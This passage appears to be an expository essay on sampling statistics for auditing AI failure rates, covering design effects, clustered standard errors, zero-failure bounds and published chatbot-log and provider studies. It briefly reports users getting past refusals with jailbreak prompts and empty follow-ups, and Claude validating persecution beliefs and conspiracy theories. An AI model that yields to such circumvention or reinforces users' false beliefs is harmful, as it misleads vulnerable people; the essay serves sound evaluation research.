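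The intraclass correlation in this service is only 0.0055, but an auditor who ignored it would publish a margin of error about half as wide as it should be. The account sizes have a *CV* of about 5.5, so (*CV*² + 1)*m̄* is 617, and the formula gives a design effect of 1 + 616 × 0.0055 = 4.4. (The actual figure is 3.7 because the heavy accounts' failure rate is closer to the overall rate than the light accounts' is, which is not reflected in the formula.) Rutterford and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation for planning trials with yes-or-no outcomes, except when the proportion is very small. This example suggests a reason for the exception, since *ρ* is close to zero even though heavy accounts fail ten times as often as light ones.

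Stratifying by activity removes the problem. If she always draws 900 light accounts, 90 regular ones and ten heavy ones, and weights each class's failure rate by its share of traffic, the standard error falls to 0.08 points and the design effect to about 1. She needs to know each account's activity before the draw, but last week's counts would be enough to sort accounts into classes.

The improvement is this large only because all heavy accounts in the invented service have the same failure rate. If half of them instead had no failures and the other half had failures in 4% of interactions, the standard error with ten heavy accounts in the sample would be about 0.35 points. She could reduce it to about 0.13 points with the same amount of reading by drawing 100 heavy accounts and reading 110 random interactions from each.

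These calculations are for the per-interaction rate. The per-account rate from the original sample of 1,000 accounts is 0.245%, with a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from light accounts, because five interactions give only a very rough measure of an account's failure rate.

### How many interactions to read in each account

For a given number of interactions, reading one in each account is the most precise design. But it costs something to reach an account, particularly for an outsider who has to find the user and persuade them to share their log. Let *c*₁ be the cost of reaching an account and *c*₂ the cost of reading one interaction. With a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

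(*c*₁ + *c*₂*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]/*m*.

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on *m*. One is *c*₁(1 − *ρ*)/*m*, which falls as she reads more in each account, and the other is *c*₂*ρm*, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*m* = √(*c*₁(1 − *ρ*)/(*c*₂*ρ*)).

The Demographic and Health Surveys use this formula to choose how many households to interview in each area, according to *Distribution and predictors associated with the use of breast cancer screening services*. If reaching an account costs ten times as much as reading an interaction, the best number of interactions to read per account is about 14 at *ρ* = 0.05 and 6 at *ρ* = 0.2. The table compares designs that cost the same as reading 20 interactions from each of 500 accounts.

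| Interactions per account | Accounts | Interactions read | Effective sample size, *ρ* = 0.05 | Effective sample size, *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,363 | 1,363 | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| 6 | 937 | 5,622 | 4,500 | 2,810 |
| 14 | 625 | 8,750 | 5,300 | 2,430 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 5,130 | 2,080 |
| 100 | 136 | 13,600 | 2,290 | 650 |

A moderate error in the number of interactions read per account reduces the effective sample size only slightly. At *ρ* = 0.05, reading 20 instead of 14 lowers it by 3%.

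A large design effect is therefore not a good reason to reject a clustered sample. At *ρ* = 0.2, reading 20 interactions per account has a design effect of 4.8, but it is about 50% more informative than reading one interaction per account for the same money. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* gives a more extreme case, the cost of checking whether quality meets a set standard while keeping both kinds of wrong verdict below 10%. At an intraclass correlation of 0.01, 26 samples from two clusters cost $1,260, and 20 samples from 20 clusters cost $10,200. These totals imply prices of $500 per cluster and $10 per sample.

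The two-cluster design depends heavily on the assumed correlation, which nobody can check with so few clusters. If the true correlation were 0.2, the 26 samples would give about as much precision as eight independent ones.

A provider's staff can pull up another account with a database query. If that costs a tenth as much as reading an interaction, the best number of interactions to read per account at *ρ* = 0.05 is one or two. For an outsider who pays 100 times as much to recruit a person as to have software judge one interaction, the best number is 44 per person.

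### Clustered standard errors

The auditor has to guess *ρ* when she plans the sample, but once she has the data she can estimate the margin of error without it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual method, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models. It amounts to this:

1. Subtract the overall failure rate from each outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
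2. Add up the results within each account.
3. Square each account's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of interactions.

Suppose a sample has four accounts with five interactions each, and two of the 20 replies are failures, an average of 0.5 per account. If both failures are in the same account, the accounts differ from that average by 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The squares of these differences add up to 3, and the standard error is √3/20, or 8.7 percentage points. If the failures are in different accounts, the squares add up to 1 and the standard error is 5 points. The ordinary formula gives 6.7 points in both cases.

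Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on tests whose questions come in groups. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, which implies a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.46. On MGSM, which puts the same 250 maths questions in ten languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.28. These figures show how much the correlation within groups can vary from one test to another, but they can't stand in for the correlation within accounts, because exam questions about one passage are not like one person's chats.

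One common way to calculate the margin of error for clustered data is the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole clusters at random many times and recalculates the result. It works well only with many clusters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on texts by five to 50 people, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. When each person wrote about 30 texts and there were fewer than 20 people, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

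Intervals based on the effective sample size had better coverage, at 93.0% with 20 people. Replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one that depends on the number of people raised coverage to 94.7%. This correction widens the margin by about 7% with 20 people and about 40% with five. Anglin tested success rates near 90%, and an auditor measuring failures that occur 1% of the time probably needs many more accounts.

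Very unequal accounts cause the same problem even in a large sample. With 1,000 accounts, the correction for few clusters makes no practical difference, although about ten of them determine the result in the invented service. With 100 accounts, a typical sample that misses the heavy ones gives a 95% interval that ends near 0.7%, well below the true value of 1.26%. The clustered standard error reflects only the accounts she drew, so she needs to stratify before the draw to make sure it includes heavy accounts.

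### When the sample contains no failures

An auditor who finds no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is *p* and she reads *n* independent interactions, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/*n*. For 10,000 interactions, the bound is about 0.03%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to tests in which researchers try to provoke harmful replies. If 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, researchers can conclude only that the rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of that size would produce no harmful replies 59% of the time.

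At any given failure rate, clustering concentrates the failures in fewer accounts, so the auditor is more likely to miss them all. For the 500 accounts with 20 interactions each, the upper bound on the failure rate therefore depends on how clustered she assumes the failures are.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 interactions are independent | 0.03% |
| *ρ* = 0.2, beta-binomial model | 0.08% |
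| *ρ* = 0.2, effective sample size of 2,080 | 0.14% |
| Each account counts once | 0.6% |

Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only a rough guide here, because it comes from a formula for variances, while an exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives each account its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. In this example, the model's bound is a little over half the bound based on the effective sample size.

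The auditor cannot estimate *ρ* from a sample with no failures. She could borrow a value from an earlier audit or from a more common kind of failure, but rare failures may cluster differently. The 0.6% bound holds for any *ρ*, even if the model always fails some accounts and never fails the others, provided she drew accounts with probability proportional to size. For dangerous failures, she should publish that bound and present any lower one as conditional on an assumed *ρ*.

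Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours a lower failure rate. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If the 10,000 interactions are independent, a clean result is about 150 times as likely at the lower rate. Under the beta-binomial model with *ρ* = 0.2, it is only about seven times as likely.

### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur's main example of clustering is the report that Anthropic released with Claude 2. The model gave a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Kaur argues that the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses rather than prompts, and that readers can't calculate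 it from the report.

If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between four and 20 responses were harmful, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of the sample. The example illustrates an unstated unit well, but the design effect for 1,640 responses in groups of five can't be more than 5, so the possible loss of precision is modest compared with that of an account with 1,100 interactions. The larger uncertainty is whether the 328 prompts were independent. Kaur notes that test prompts often come from a small number of templates, and if these did, the interval for the rate per prompt is too narrow as well.

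The question of what counts as one trial also arises when an expert attacks a model by hand. Kaur counts a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, as one trial. Kaur reviewed nine public reports by AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the reports included how strongly the trials were correlated.

### Following a failure to its neighbours

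When failures are rare and concentrated, an auditor who finds one will want to search near it. In *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, Thompson (1989) worked out how to do this and still get an unbiased estimate. The surveyor draws a random sample. Whenever a unit meets a set condition, such as containing a rare bird, she adds its neighbours to the sample, and she repeats this with the added units until no new unit qualifies. In one of Thompson's illustrations, an initial sample of ten squares on a map of 400 grows to 45.

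In an AI audit, the auditor could sample accounts and, whenever one has at least one failure, also read every account that uses the same prompt template. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts have failures, of which 50 share a template and the other 50 have nothing in common. The auditor draws 1,000 accounts. If her draw includes one of the 50 that share a template, she will read all 50, and about 50 of her roughly 1,050 accounts will have failures. That is nearly 5%, while the true share is 0.1%.

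The weights correct for this. Thompson calls a connected group of units that meet the condition a network. If there are *N* units in the population and *n*₁ in the initial sample, the chance of finding a network of *x* units is

*α* = 1 − C(*N* − *x*, *n*₁)/C(*N*, *n*₁),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For the 50 accounts it is 39.5%, so each of them gets a weight of 1/0.395, or about 2.5, instead of the usual 100. The network adds 127 accounts to the estimate when she finds it and none when she doesn't, which averages out at 50. She leaves out any account that she read only as a neighbour and found to be clean, because she can't tell how many other networks it borders and so can't calculate its chance of selection. PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide from a US national laboratory, uses the same weights to estimate average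 levels of soil contamination.

The extra reading adds little precision if she only wants to know how many accounts are affected. In this example, the standard error of her estimate falls from 99 accounts to 94. Thompson shows that the gain depends on how much the values vary within a network, and here they don't vary because every account in the network is affected.

The gain is much larger if she counts failures and a few accounts have most of them. Suppose one of the 50 accounts has 1,000 failures and every other affected account has one. An ordinary sample of 1,000 accounts has a 1% chance of including the large one, while the adaptive sample has a 39.5% chance. The standard error of the total falls from about 9,950 failures to about 1,300. Even the smaller error is more than the true total of 1,099, so she would also need a larger initial sample.

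Her budget may not cover a large network. One proxy service that Anthropic described ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and a single hit could require her to read all of them. If she stops partway, she won't know the network's size and can't calculate its weight.

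## How strongly interactions cluster in public conversation logs

Clustering by user reduces the precision of estimates much more in some public logs of chatbot use than in others. After allowing for repeat users, an estimate from one set of 29,936 conversations was about as precise as one from 700 independent conversations, while an estimate from another set of 14,966 was about as precise as one from 10,000. No published study seems to measure how strongly a model's failures cluster by account, but figures from these logs give a rough range.

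### What the logs record about users

The two main public logs are WildChat, from a free chatbot, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a demonstration site where visitors could choose between models. The table combines details from Zhao and colleagues and from Kireyev's *RAW* (2026), a study of how users react to refusals.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
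| Users, as counted by the collectors | 204,736 network addresses | 210,479 |
| User identifier in the release | Hashed IP address | None |
| Location | Country and state | None |
| Time | Timestamp | None (all from April to August 2023) |
| Device | Browser version and accepted languages | None |

A hashed address is a code that replaces the real one, so an analyst can see that two conversations came from the same address but not which address it was. Neither log has accounts. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, an analyst can group interactions by conversation or by similar wording, but can't tell which conversations came from the same person.

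Margins of error suffer more when one person has several addresses than when several people share one. If one person appears under three addresses, the analyst treats that person's conversations as three independent clusters, and the interval comes out too narrow. Treating two strangers who share an address as one cluster does little harm, because clustered standard errors allow for any degree of resemblance within a cluster, including none.

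Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, tried to identify WildChat users who appeared under more than one IP address. They merged addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. This method can also merge strangers who copied the same template. Zhao and colleagues found that browser details rarely change during a conversation because they usually depend on the device, so an analyst could also use them to judge whether two addresses belong to the same user.

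IP addresses identified users less reliably as the log grew. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses late in the larger release, WildChat-4.8M. Software caused these spikes by sending prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation. After they removed probable shared networks, the log averaged 1.4 conversations per address, compared with 5.1 in the original release. If one program sends its requests through a thousand addresses, clustering by address treats it as a thousand independent users.

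### Measuring the effect of a refusal

In a November 2026 study, Kireyev examined whether users give up when a chatbot refuses a request. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the reply, so comparing users who were refused with the rest would mislead. For the model Koala-13b, users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the gap to 3 points.

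The study relies on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. One request for an invented television episode based on the film *Encanto* appears word for word in ten conversations with the same model, which refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message when the first reply was a refusal with how often they did when it was an answer to a similar prompt. The comparison adjusted for the prompt's text and its score from OpenAI's moderation tool.

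Kireyev estimated how a refusal changes the chance of another message in 19 "cells", each pairing one of 15 models with one pool of conversations. Nine cells come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, three from WildChat's general traffic, and seven from a WildChat sample enriched with risky prompts. Every estimate uses only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01. Thirteen cells had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero.

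For the nine precise WildChat cells, Kireyev calculated 95% intervals in two ways, treating all conversations as independent and clustering them by hashed address. The largest cell contains 36,410 conversations with GPT-4-Turbo (1106), a version from November 2023, and 92.9% of them came from addresses that appear more than once. The estimated effect is −13.4 points with both methods, but clustering widens the interval from [−14.6, −12.2] to [−19.7, −7.1].

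### Design effects from the two sets of intervals

An interval's width is proportional to the standard error, so the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two widths. For GPT-4-Turbo (1106), the widths are 12.6 and 2.4 points, which gives a design effect of about 28. The table lists the design effects for the other cells, calculated the same way. Because Kireyev's intervals are rounded, the smallest design effects are only approximate.

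| Model | Pool | Conversations | Conversations per address | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | High-risk | 29,936 | 3.0 | 43 | 700 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (1106) | High-risk | 36,410 | 8.1 | 28 | 1,300 |
| GPT-4 (0314) | High-risk | 21,400 | 5.4 | 7 | 3,000 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (0125) | High-risk | 24,769 | 6.7 | 5 | 4,900 |
| GPT-4o-mini | High-risk | 19,231 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4,300 |
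| GPT-4.1-mini | High-risk | 20,690 | 20.3 | 1.6 | 13,000 |
| GPT-4o | High-risk | 14,966 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 10,000 |
| GPT-4o | General | 5,822 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General | 7,348 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 5,400 |

The average number of conversations per address is a poor guide to how much precision is lost to clustering. GPT-3.5-turbo averages only three conversations per address but has the largest design effect. Accounting for clustering multiplies its standard error by 6.55, and the design effect is the square of that ratio, about 42.9. A design effect can't exceed the size of the largest cluster, so at least one address must have supplied 43 conversations or more.

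The GPT-4.1-mini cell has 20 conversations per address but a design effect of only about 1.6. Kireyev's figures imply that only about 2% of the refused users in that cell would have sent another message even if the model had answered. If almost nobody continues, users can't differ much in how often they continue, but their failure rates could still differ a great deal. An auditor therefore can't apply a design effect measured for one outcome to another, even in the same log.

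The measured design effect also depends on the choice of cluster. The LMSYS cells have no user identifier, so Kireyev clustered conversations whose opening prompts were nearly identical. This widened the four precise LMSYS intervals by at most 6%, but they may still be much too narrow. In the WildChat cells, where both methods are possible, clustering by prompt gives GPT-3.5-turbo a design effect of about 13, compared with 43 when clustering by address.

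For GPT-4o in the high-risk pool, clustering is instead stronger by prompt (a design effect of about 2.8) than by address (about 1.5). Similar prompts evidently came from many different addresses, perhaps from software or from people copying text they found online. An auditor with such a log should calculate both intervals and be wary of relying on the narrower one.

All these design effects concern the estimated effect of a refusal among risky prompts, so they do not transfer directly to a simple failure rate. A failure rate in the same conversations could have a larger design effect, because comparing refused and answered conversations from the same user partly cancels out that user's general habits, which would remain in a simple rate. It could also have a smaller one, because Kireyev's method gives some conversations much larger weights than others, which can let a few users dominate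 the result.

### Three results that lost significance

If Kireyev had treated conversations as independent, ten of the 13 precise cells would have shown a statistically significant effect. Nine would have indicated that refusals drive users away, and the GPT-3.5-turbo cell would have indicated the opposite. After accounting for clustering, seven results remain significant, and all seven indicate that refusals drive users away.

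Clustering by prompt moved the upper end of Koala-13b's interval from just below zero to +0.2. It widened the interval for GPT-4o-mini in the high-risk pool from [−8.0, −1.7] to [−11.5, +1.8], and the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo from [+6.0, +10.3] to [−5.9, +22.2]. The narrower GPT-3.5-turbo interval would have been strong evidence that refusing a request makes people more likely to keep talking to the chatbot.

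That apparent effect came largely from people who submitted the same request repeatedly. About 76% of the conversations in the GPT-3.5-turbo cell came from repeat addresses. Kireyev also estimated the effect by pairing each refused prompt with a similar one that the model had answered, and 455 of the 739 pairs were almost word-for-word copies. In one pair, the same address had twice submitted a well-known jailbreak, a text meant to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The user left when the model refused and continued when it complied.

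The messages users sent after a refusal also show persistence. Of the follow-ups that contained any text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. Empty messages made up 41% of all follow-ups after a refusal, compared with 1.3% after an answer. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check that reply often contained the content the model had just refused to give. Kireyev's measure counts these messages as continued use, although they give little reason to think users liked being refused.

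When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different addresses, the estimate fell from +7.0 points to +1.9, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. The prompts in these pairs are less similar, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. The drop still supports the explanation that a persistent group of users produced the positive result.

Clustered standard errors widened the interval around +8.2 but did not change the estimate, and Kireyev points out that they cannot correct for one conversation influencing another. Failure rates have the same problem. Someone who gets a bad reply and resubmits the prompt in ten new conversations may add ten more failures to the log, and no method of calculating the margin of error will remove them.

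### Clustering within conversations

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, April 2026, since revised) examines interactions within 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four chatbots. The conversations contain 11,639 interactions, and one user supplied 79.1% of them. A language model labelled each reply for manipulation and two related features. Schessl then tested whether 66 measures of the text, such as how much its meaning changed from one reply to the next, were correlated with those labels.

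Schessl ran 113 tests on pooled interactions, treating them as independent, and 65 were significant after correction for multiple testing. Schessl then repeated the tests with a method that resamples whole conversations and allows for dependence between successive interactions. Thirty of the 65, or 46.2%, were no longer significant. Some of those 30 associations may be real but too weak for the stricter test to confirm. With a different treatment of measures that have no proper value at the start of a conversation, the share was 36.1%.

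One cumulative measure correlated with manipulative replies at 0.186 across 11,395 interactions, but at only 0.024 within conversations, so most of the association came from differences between conversations. About 40% of the variation in the manipulation label was between conversations, whereas persistence from one reply to the next alone would have produced about 3.5%.

Some of this clustering may come from the judge. Its input included a summary of the whole conversation and its own verdicts on the previous five interactions, so flagging one reply could have made it more likely to flag the next. An auditor who uses software to label failures can reduce this risk by withholding the software's earlier verdicts from its input.

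Resampling conversations also treats one person's conversations as independent of each other. When Schessl removed the dominant user, 27 of the remaining 40 significant associations (67.5%) failed the stricter test, compared with 47.8% for all four users. Four people are far too few to show how much users differ in general.

Schessl found much smaller losses in three public collections of conversations between people. None of the 23 significant associations in DailyDialog or the 11 in MELD failed, and one of 19 failed in Switchboard, a set of telephone calls. Clustering changed almost no verdicts because each collection has at least 1,000 conversations and the labels, such as whether an utterance is a question, tend not to persist from one utterance to the next. It could still have widened the intervals.

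A fourth collection, AnnoMI, contains demonstrations of counselling sessions. Schessl calculated intervals for 24 correlations in it, resampling either single utterances or whole videos. Resampling whole videos widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.725 (a design effect of about 3) and a maximum of 4.0 (a design effect of 16). Only five of the 24 intervals came to include zero as a result, so ignoring the clustering might make little difference to someone who only wants to know whether a correlation exists. But an auditor who ignored it when publishing a failure rate would understate the margin of error.

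### A range for failure rates

The nearest direct estimate of an intraclass correlation is for users' behaviour within conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied how users responded to 368,644 replies from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the replies. The intraclass correlation by conversation was 0.207, or 0.184 after adjustment for topic, model and other features.

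A user may dispute a correct reply or accept a wrong one, so this correlation does not measure how failures cluster. Interactions in one conversation share a context, which probably makes them more alike than interactions from an account's separate conversations. So 0.2 is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the correlation within an account.

*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) reports correlations by person, mostly between 0.54 and 0.82, for users' ratings of messages written by a language model. Those ratings partly reflect each person's habit of giving high or low scores, so they are weak evidence of how often the model failed each person.

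Published tables on WildChat allow a rougher calculation for toxic content. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven popular jailbreak prompts, by at most 1,297 addresses. Automated tools flagged between 16% and 71% of the replies to these prompts as toxic, compared with 6.6% of replies in the whole log. The share of variance that lies between groups is

sum of [group's share of interactions × (group's rate − overall rate)²]/[overall rate × (1 − overall rate)].

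If each jailbreak is treated as its own group and all other prompts as one more group, the grouping accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in toxic replies, even though jailbreak prompts make up only 0.4% of interactions.

Fiction gives a higher figure. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of the English conversations in the first WildChat release involved fiction. Their counts imply that 34.7% of the fiction conversations contained something toxic, from either the user or the model, compared with 7.2% of the others. The same formula gives

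[0.34 × (34.7% − 16.5%)² + 0.66 × (7.2% − 16.5%)²]/(16.5% × 83.5%) = 0.12.

This would be the intraclass correlation by user if each person wrote only fiction or no fiction, and if everyone in each group had the same rate of toxic conversations. People who mix fiction with other uses would lower it, and differences in rates within the groups would raise it. The jailbreak calculation makes similar assumptions.

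A correlation between 0.015 and 0.2 therefore seems plausible for fairly common failures that depend on what people ask about. For the earlier sample of 500 accounts with 20 interactions each, a correlation of 0.015 gives a design effect of 1.3 and an effective sample size of 7,800, while a correlation of 0.2 gives a design effect of 4.8 and an effective sample size of about 2,100. The correlation could be well below 0.015 for rarer failures, as in the invented service, where it was 0.0055.

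Even a modest correlation can greatly reduce precision if the auditor analyses everything each user wrote. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the users who wrote fiction supplied more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Their estimate of 10,082 users presumably covers only people who wrote fiction, because WildChat has far more than 12,947 addresses. In that case, about 200 people wrote an average of some 770 fiction conversations each. If they wrote nothing else, they alone would give the 34% fiction share a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, whereas the ordinary formula gives 0.06. The design effect would then be about 400, and the 573,453 English conversations would be about as informative on this question as 1,400 independent ones.

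## What providers find when they sample their own records

Providers can sample accounts, conversations or single messages from the same records, and the rate they find depends on which they sample. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot. Providers also know their total traffic, so unlike someone working from a public log, they can convert these rates into numbers of people and messages.

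### Three samples of ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is based on three samples of user messages. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, drew the samples and had software classify the messages, so nobody on the team read any of them.

| Who could enter the sample | How the researchers drew it | What a plain average estimates |
|---|---|---|
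| Logged-in users of consumer plans | About 1.1 million conversations at random, then one message from each | The average over conversations |
| About 130,000 users with public information on their job or education | 1.58 million messages, with each user represented in proportion to use | The per-message rate for these users |
| The same 130,000 users | Up to six messages from each user | Roughly the per-account rate for these users |

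The first sample doesn't quite measure shares of messages, although the results are worded that way. A message in a long conversation is less likely to be selected, like an adult in a large household when surveyors interview one person per home, so it needs a larger weight. The researchers reweighted the sample by each day's total messages, but they don't mention a weight for conversation length when they describe the sampling.

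This could affect their main result. They estimate that 27% of messages in June 2025 were related to work, and multiply this by an exact count of 2,627 million messages a day to get 716 million work messages. If work conversations averaged twice as many messages as other conversations, the true share would be 43%, or about 1.1 billion work messages a day.

But the design almost eliminates clustering, because few accounts can appear more than once among 1.1 million conversations spread over 13 months and hundreds of millions of users.

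The third sample comes close to a per-account rate because someone who sent 1,000 messages contributes no more messages to it than someone who sent six. But someone who sent one message still counts a sixth as much as either, unless the researchers average within each account first.

Among the 130,000 users, the share of messages about work was well above the overall 27% in every education and occupation group. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post, quotes shares ranging from 37% for users without a bachelor's degree to 48% for those with some graduate education, and from 40% for non-professional jobs to 57% for computer-related ones.

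Part of the gap comes from timing, because these users' messages go back to May 2024, when work made up more of the traffic. But the first sample covers nearly the same period, and about 366,000 of its 1.1 million messages, or 33%, were work-related before reweighting. The rest of the gap must come from who these users are or how the sample weights them. People with a public record of their job probably use ChatGPT more for work, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that the group may not be representative. They could isolate the effect of the weights by comparing the work share in the two samples of the same 130,000 people.

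The researchers excluded business and education plans, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. They also excluded deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. But the daily total of 2,627 million covers all consumer plans, so the figure of 716 million depends on the assumption that the excluded users use ChatGPT for work as much as everyone else.

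The banned accounts hardly matter for a study of work habits, but they might be the most important accounts on the service for an audit of dangerous replies. Deletions can also distort a trend. If the researchers applied the exclusions at the end of the period, users would have had more than a year to delete a conversation from May 2024 but only weeks to delete one from June 2025.

### Users and messages in distress

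OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the clearest published example of two estimands side by side, with rates both by user and by message for three kinds of distress. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 per user. With those totals, the rates convert as follows.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users | Messages | Messages per affected user |
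|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 | 1.8 million | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.05 million | 5.4 million | 5.1 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) | 1.05 million | 9 million | At most 8.6 |

The last column depends on the average number of messages per user, not on the size of the service. For psychosis or mania it is (0.01%/0.07%) × 26 = 3.7.

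The calculation assumes that the July average still held in October, that both rates cover the same users and the same week, and that OpenAI counts a user as affected if at least one message shows the sign. It also assumes that "messages" means users' messages. If OpenAI's total includes the chatbot's replies, the figures in the last column double. The rates are also rounded, so 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. Allowing for rounding, the figure for psychosis or mania is between 1.7 and 5.9, and the figure for emotional reliance is between 4.1 and 6.2.

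The share of users covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts in general. Some of the 9 million messages therefore come from people outside the 1.05 million, so the average of 8.6 messages per person is an upper limit.

These rates also show how strongly distress clusters by account. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, but if the 1.8 million messages with such signs had been spread at random, they would have come from nearly 1.8 million users, or 0.26% of the total.

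If every affected user sends 26 messages a week and 3.7 of them show the sign, the intraclass correlation is roughly 0.11. This is the chance, given one such message, that another from the same user also shows the sign (2.7/25). For emotional reliance, the correlation is about 0.17. Both values fall within the range of 0.015 to 0.2 that seemed plausible from public logs. If affected users instead send 100 messages a week, the values drop to about 0.03 and 0.04. An uneven spread among affected users would raise the values. These correlations describe what users write, and the model's failures may cluster differently.

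Clustering doesn't prove that the software is right, because a novelist writing about a character with psychosis could trigger it in every message. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, as in screening for a rare disease.

The figures in the table count users in distress, most of whom may have received a good reply, so none of them is a failure rate. OpenAI reports only a relative improvement in the replies in real traffic. An update produced 65% fewer undesired replies than the August version of GPT-5 in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

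OpenAI's test results can't fill the gap because OpenAI chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail. The updated model gave compliant replies to 91% of more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm. It would be a mistake to apply the other 9% to 9 million messages and infer 810,000 bad replies a week.

### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's largest published study of possible harm to users, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), counts conversations. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer service Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for exchanges that could lead someone to form false beliefs, or to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

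They first had a small model discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent. A stronger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. It rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the user showed signs of having come to hold a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

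That interval is about as wide as the one the ordinary formula gives for 720 cases among 1.5 million independent conversations. If some users had several such conversations in the week and the design effect were 4, the interval would run from about 0.041% to 0.055%.

The first filter matters at least as much. It kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs in a validation test. If it lost the same share of the cases where a belief took hold, the true rate is about 0.053%, which is above the published interval. Sharma and colleagues regard their estimate as a likely lower bound because people may never return to the conversation to reveal what they did.

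The severe category is harder to assess. The stronger model's rating was within one grade of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one grade apart, so a model that rated every moderate case as severe could pass that check.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. This is a count of conversations, so it doesn't give the number of people affected or a rate per interaction. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, so readers can't tell whether the same users came back every day. In one group of severe cases, Claude validated beliefs about persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and each of these conversations counts once, just as a conversation with a single question does.

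To study trends, the team instead used conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common among these conversations over that period. Users choose when to give feedback, and Sharma and colleagues list a change in who does so as one possible explanation. The December sample supports an estimate of how common such cases were that week, but the feedback data are weaker evidence that they became more common overall.

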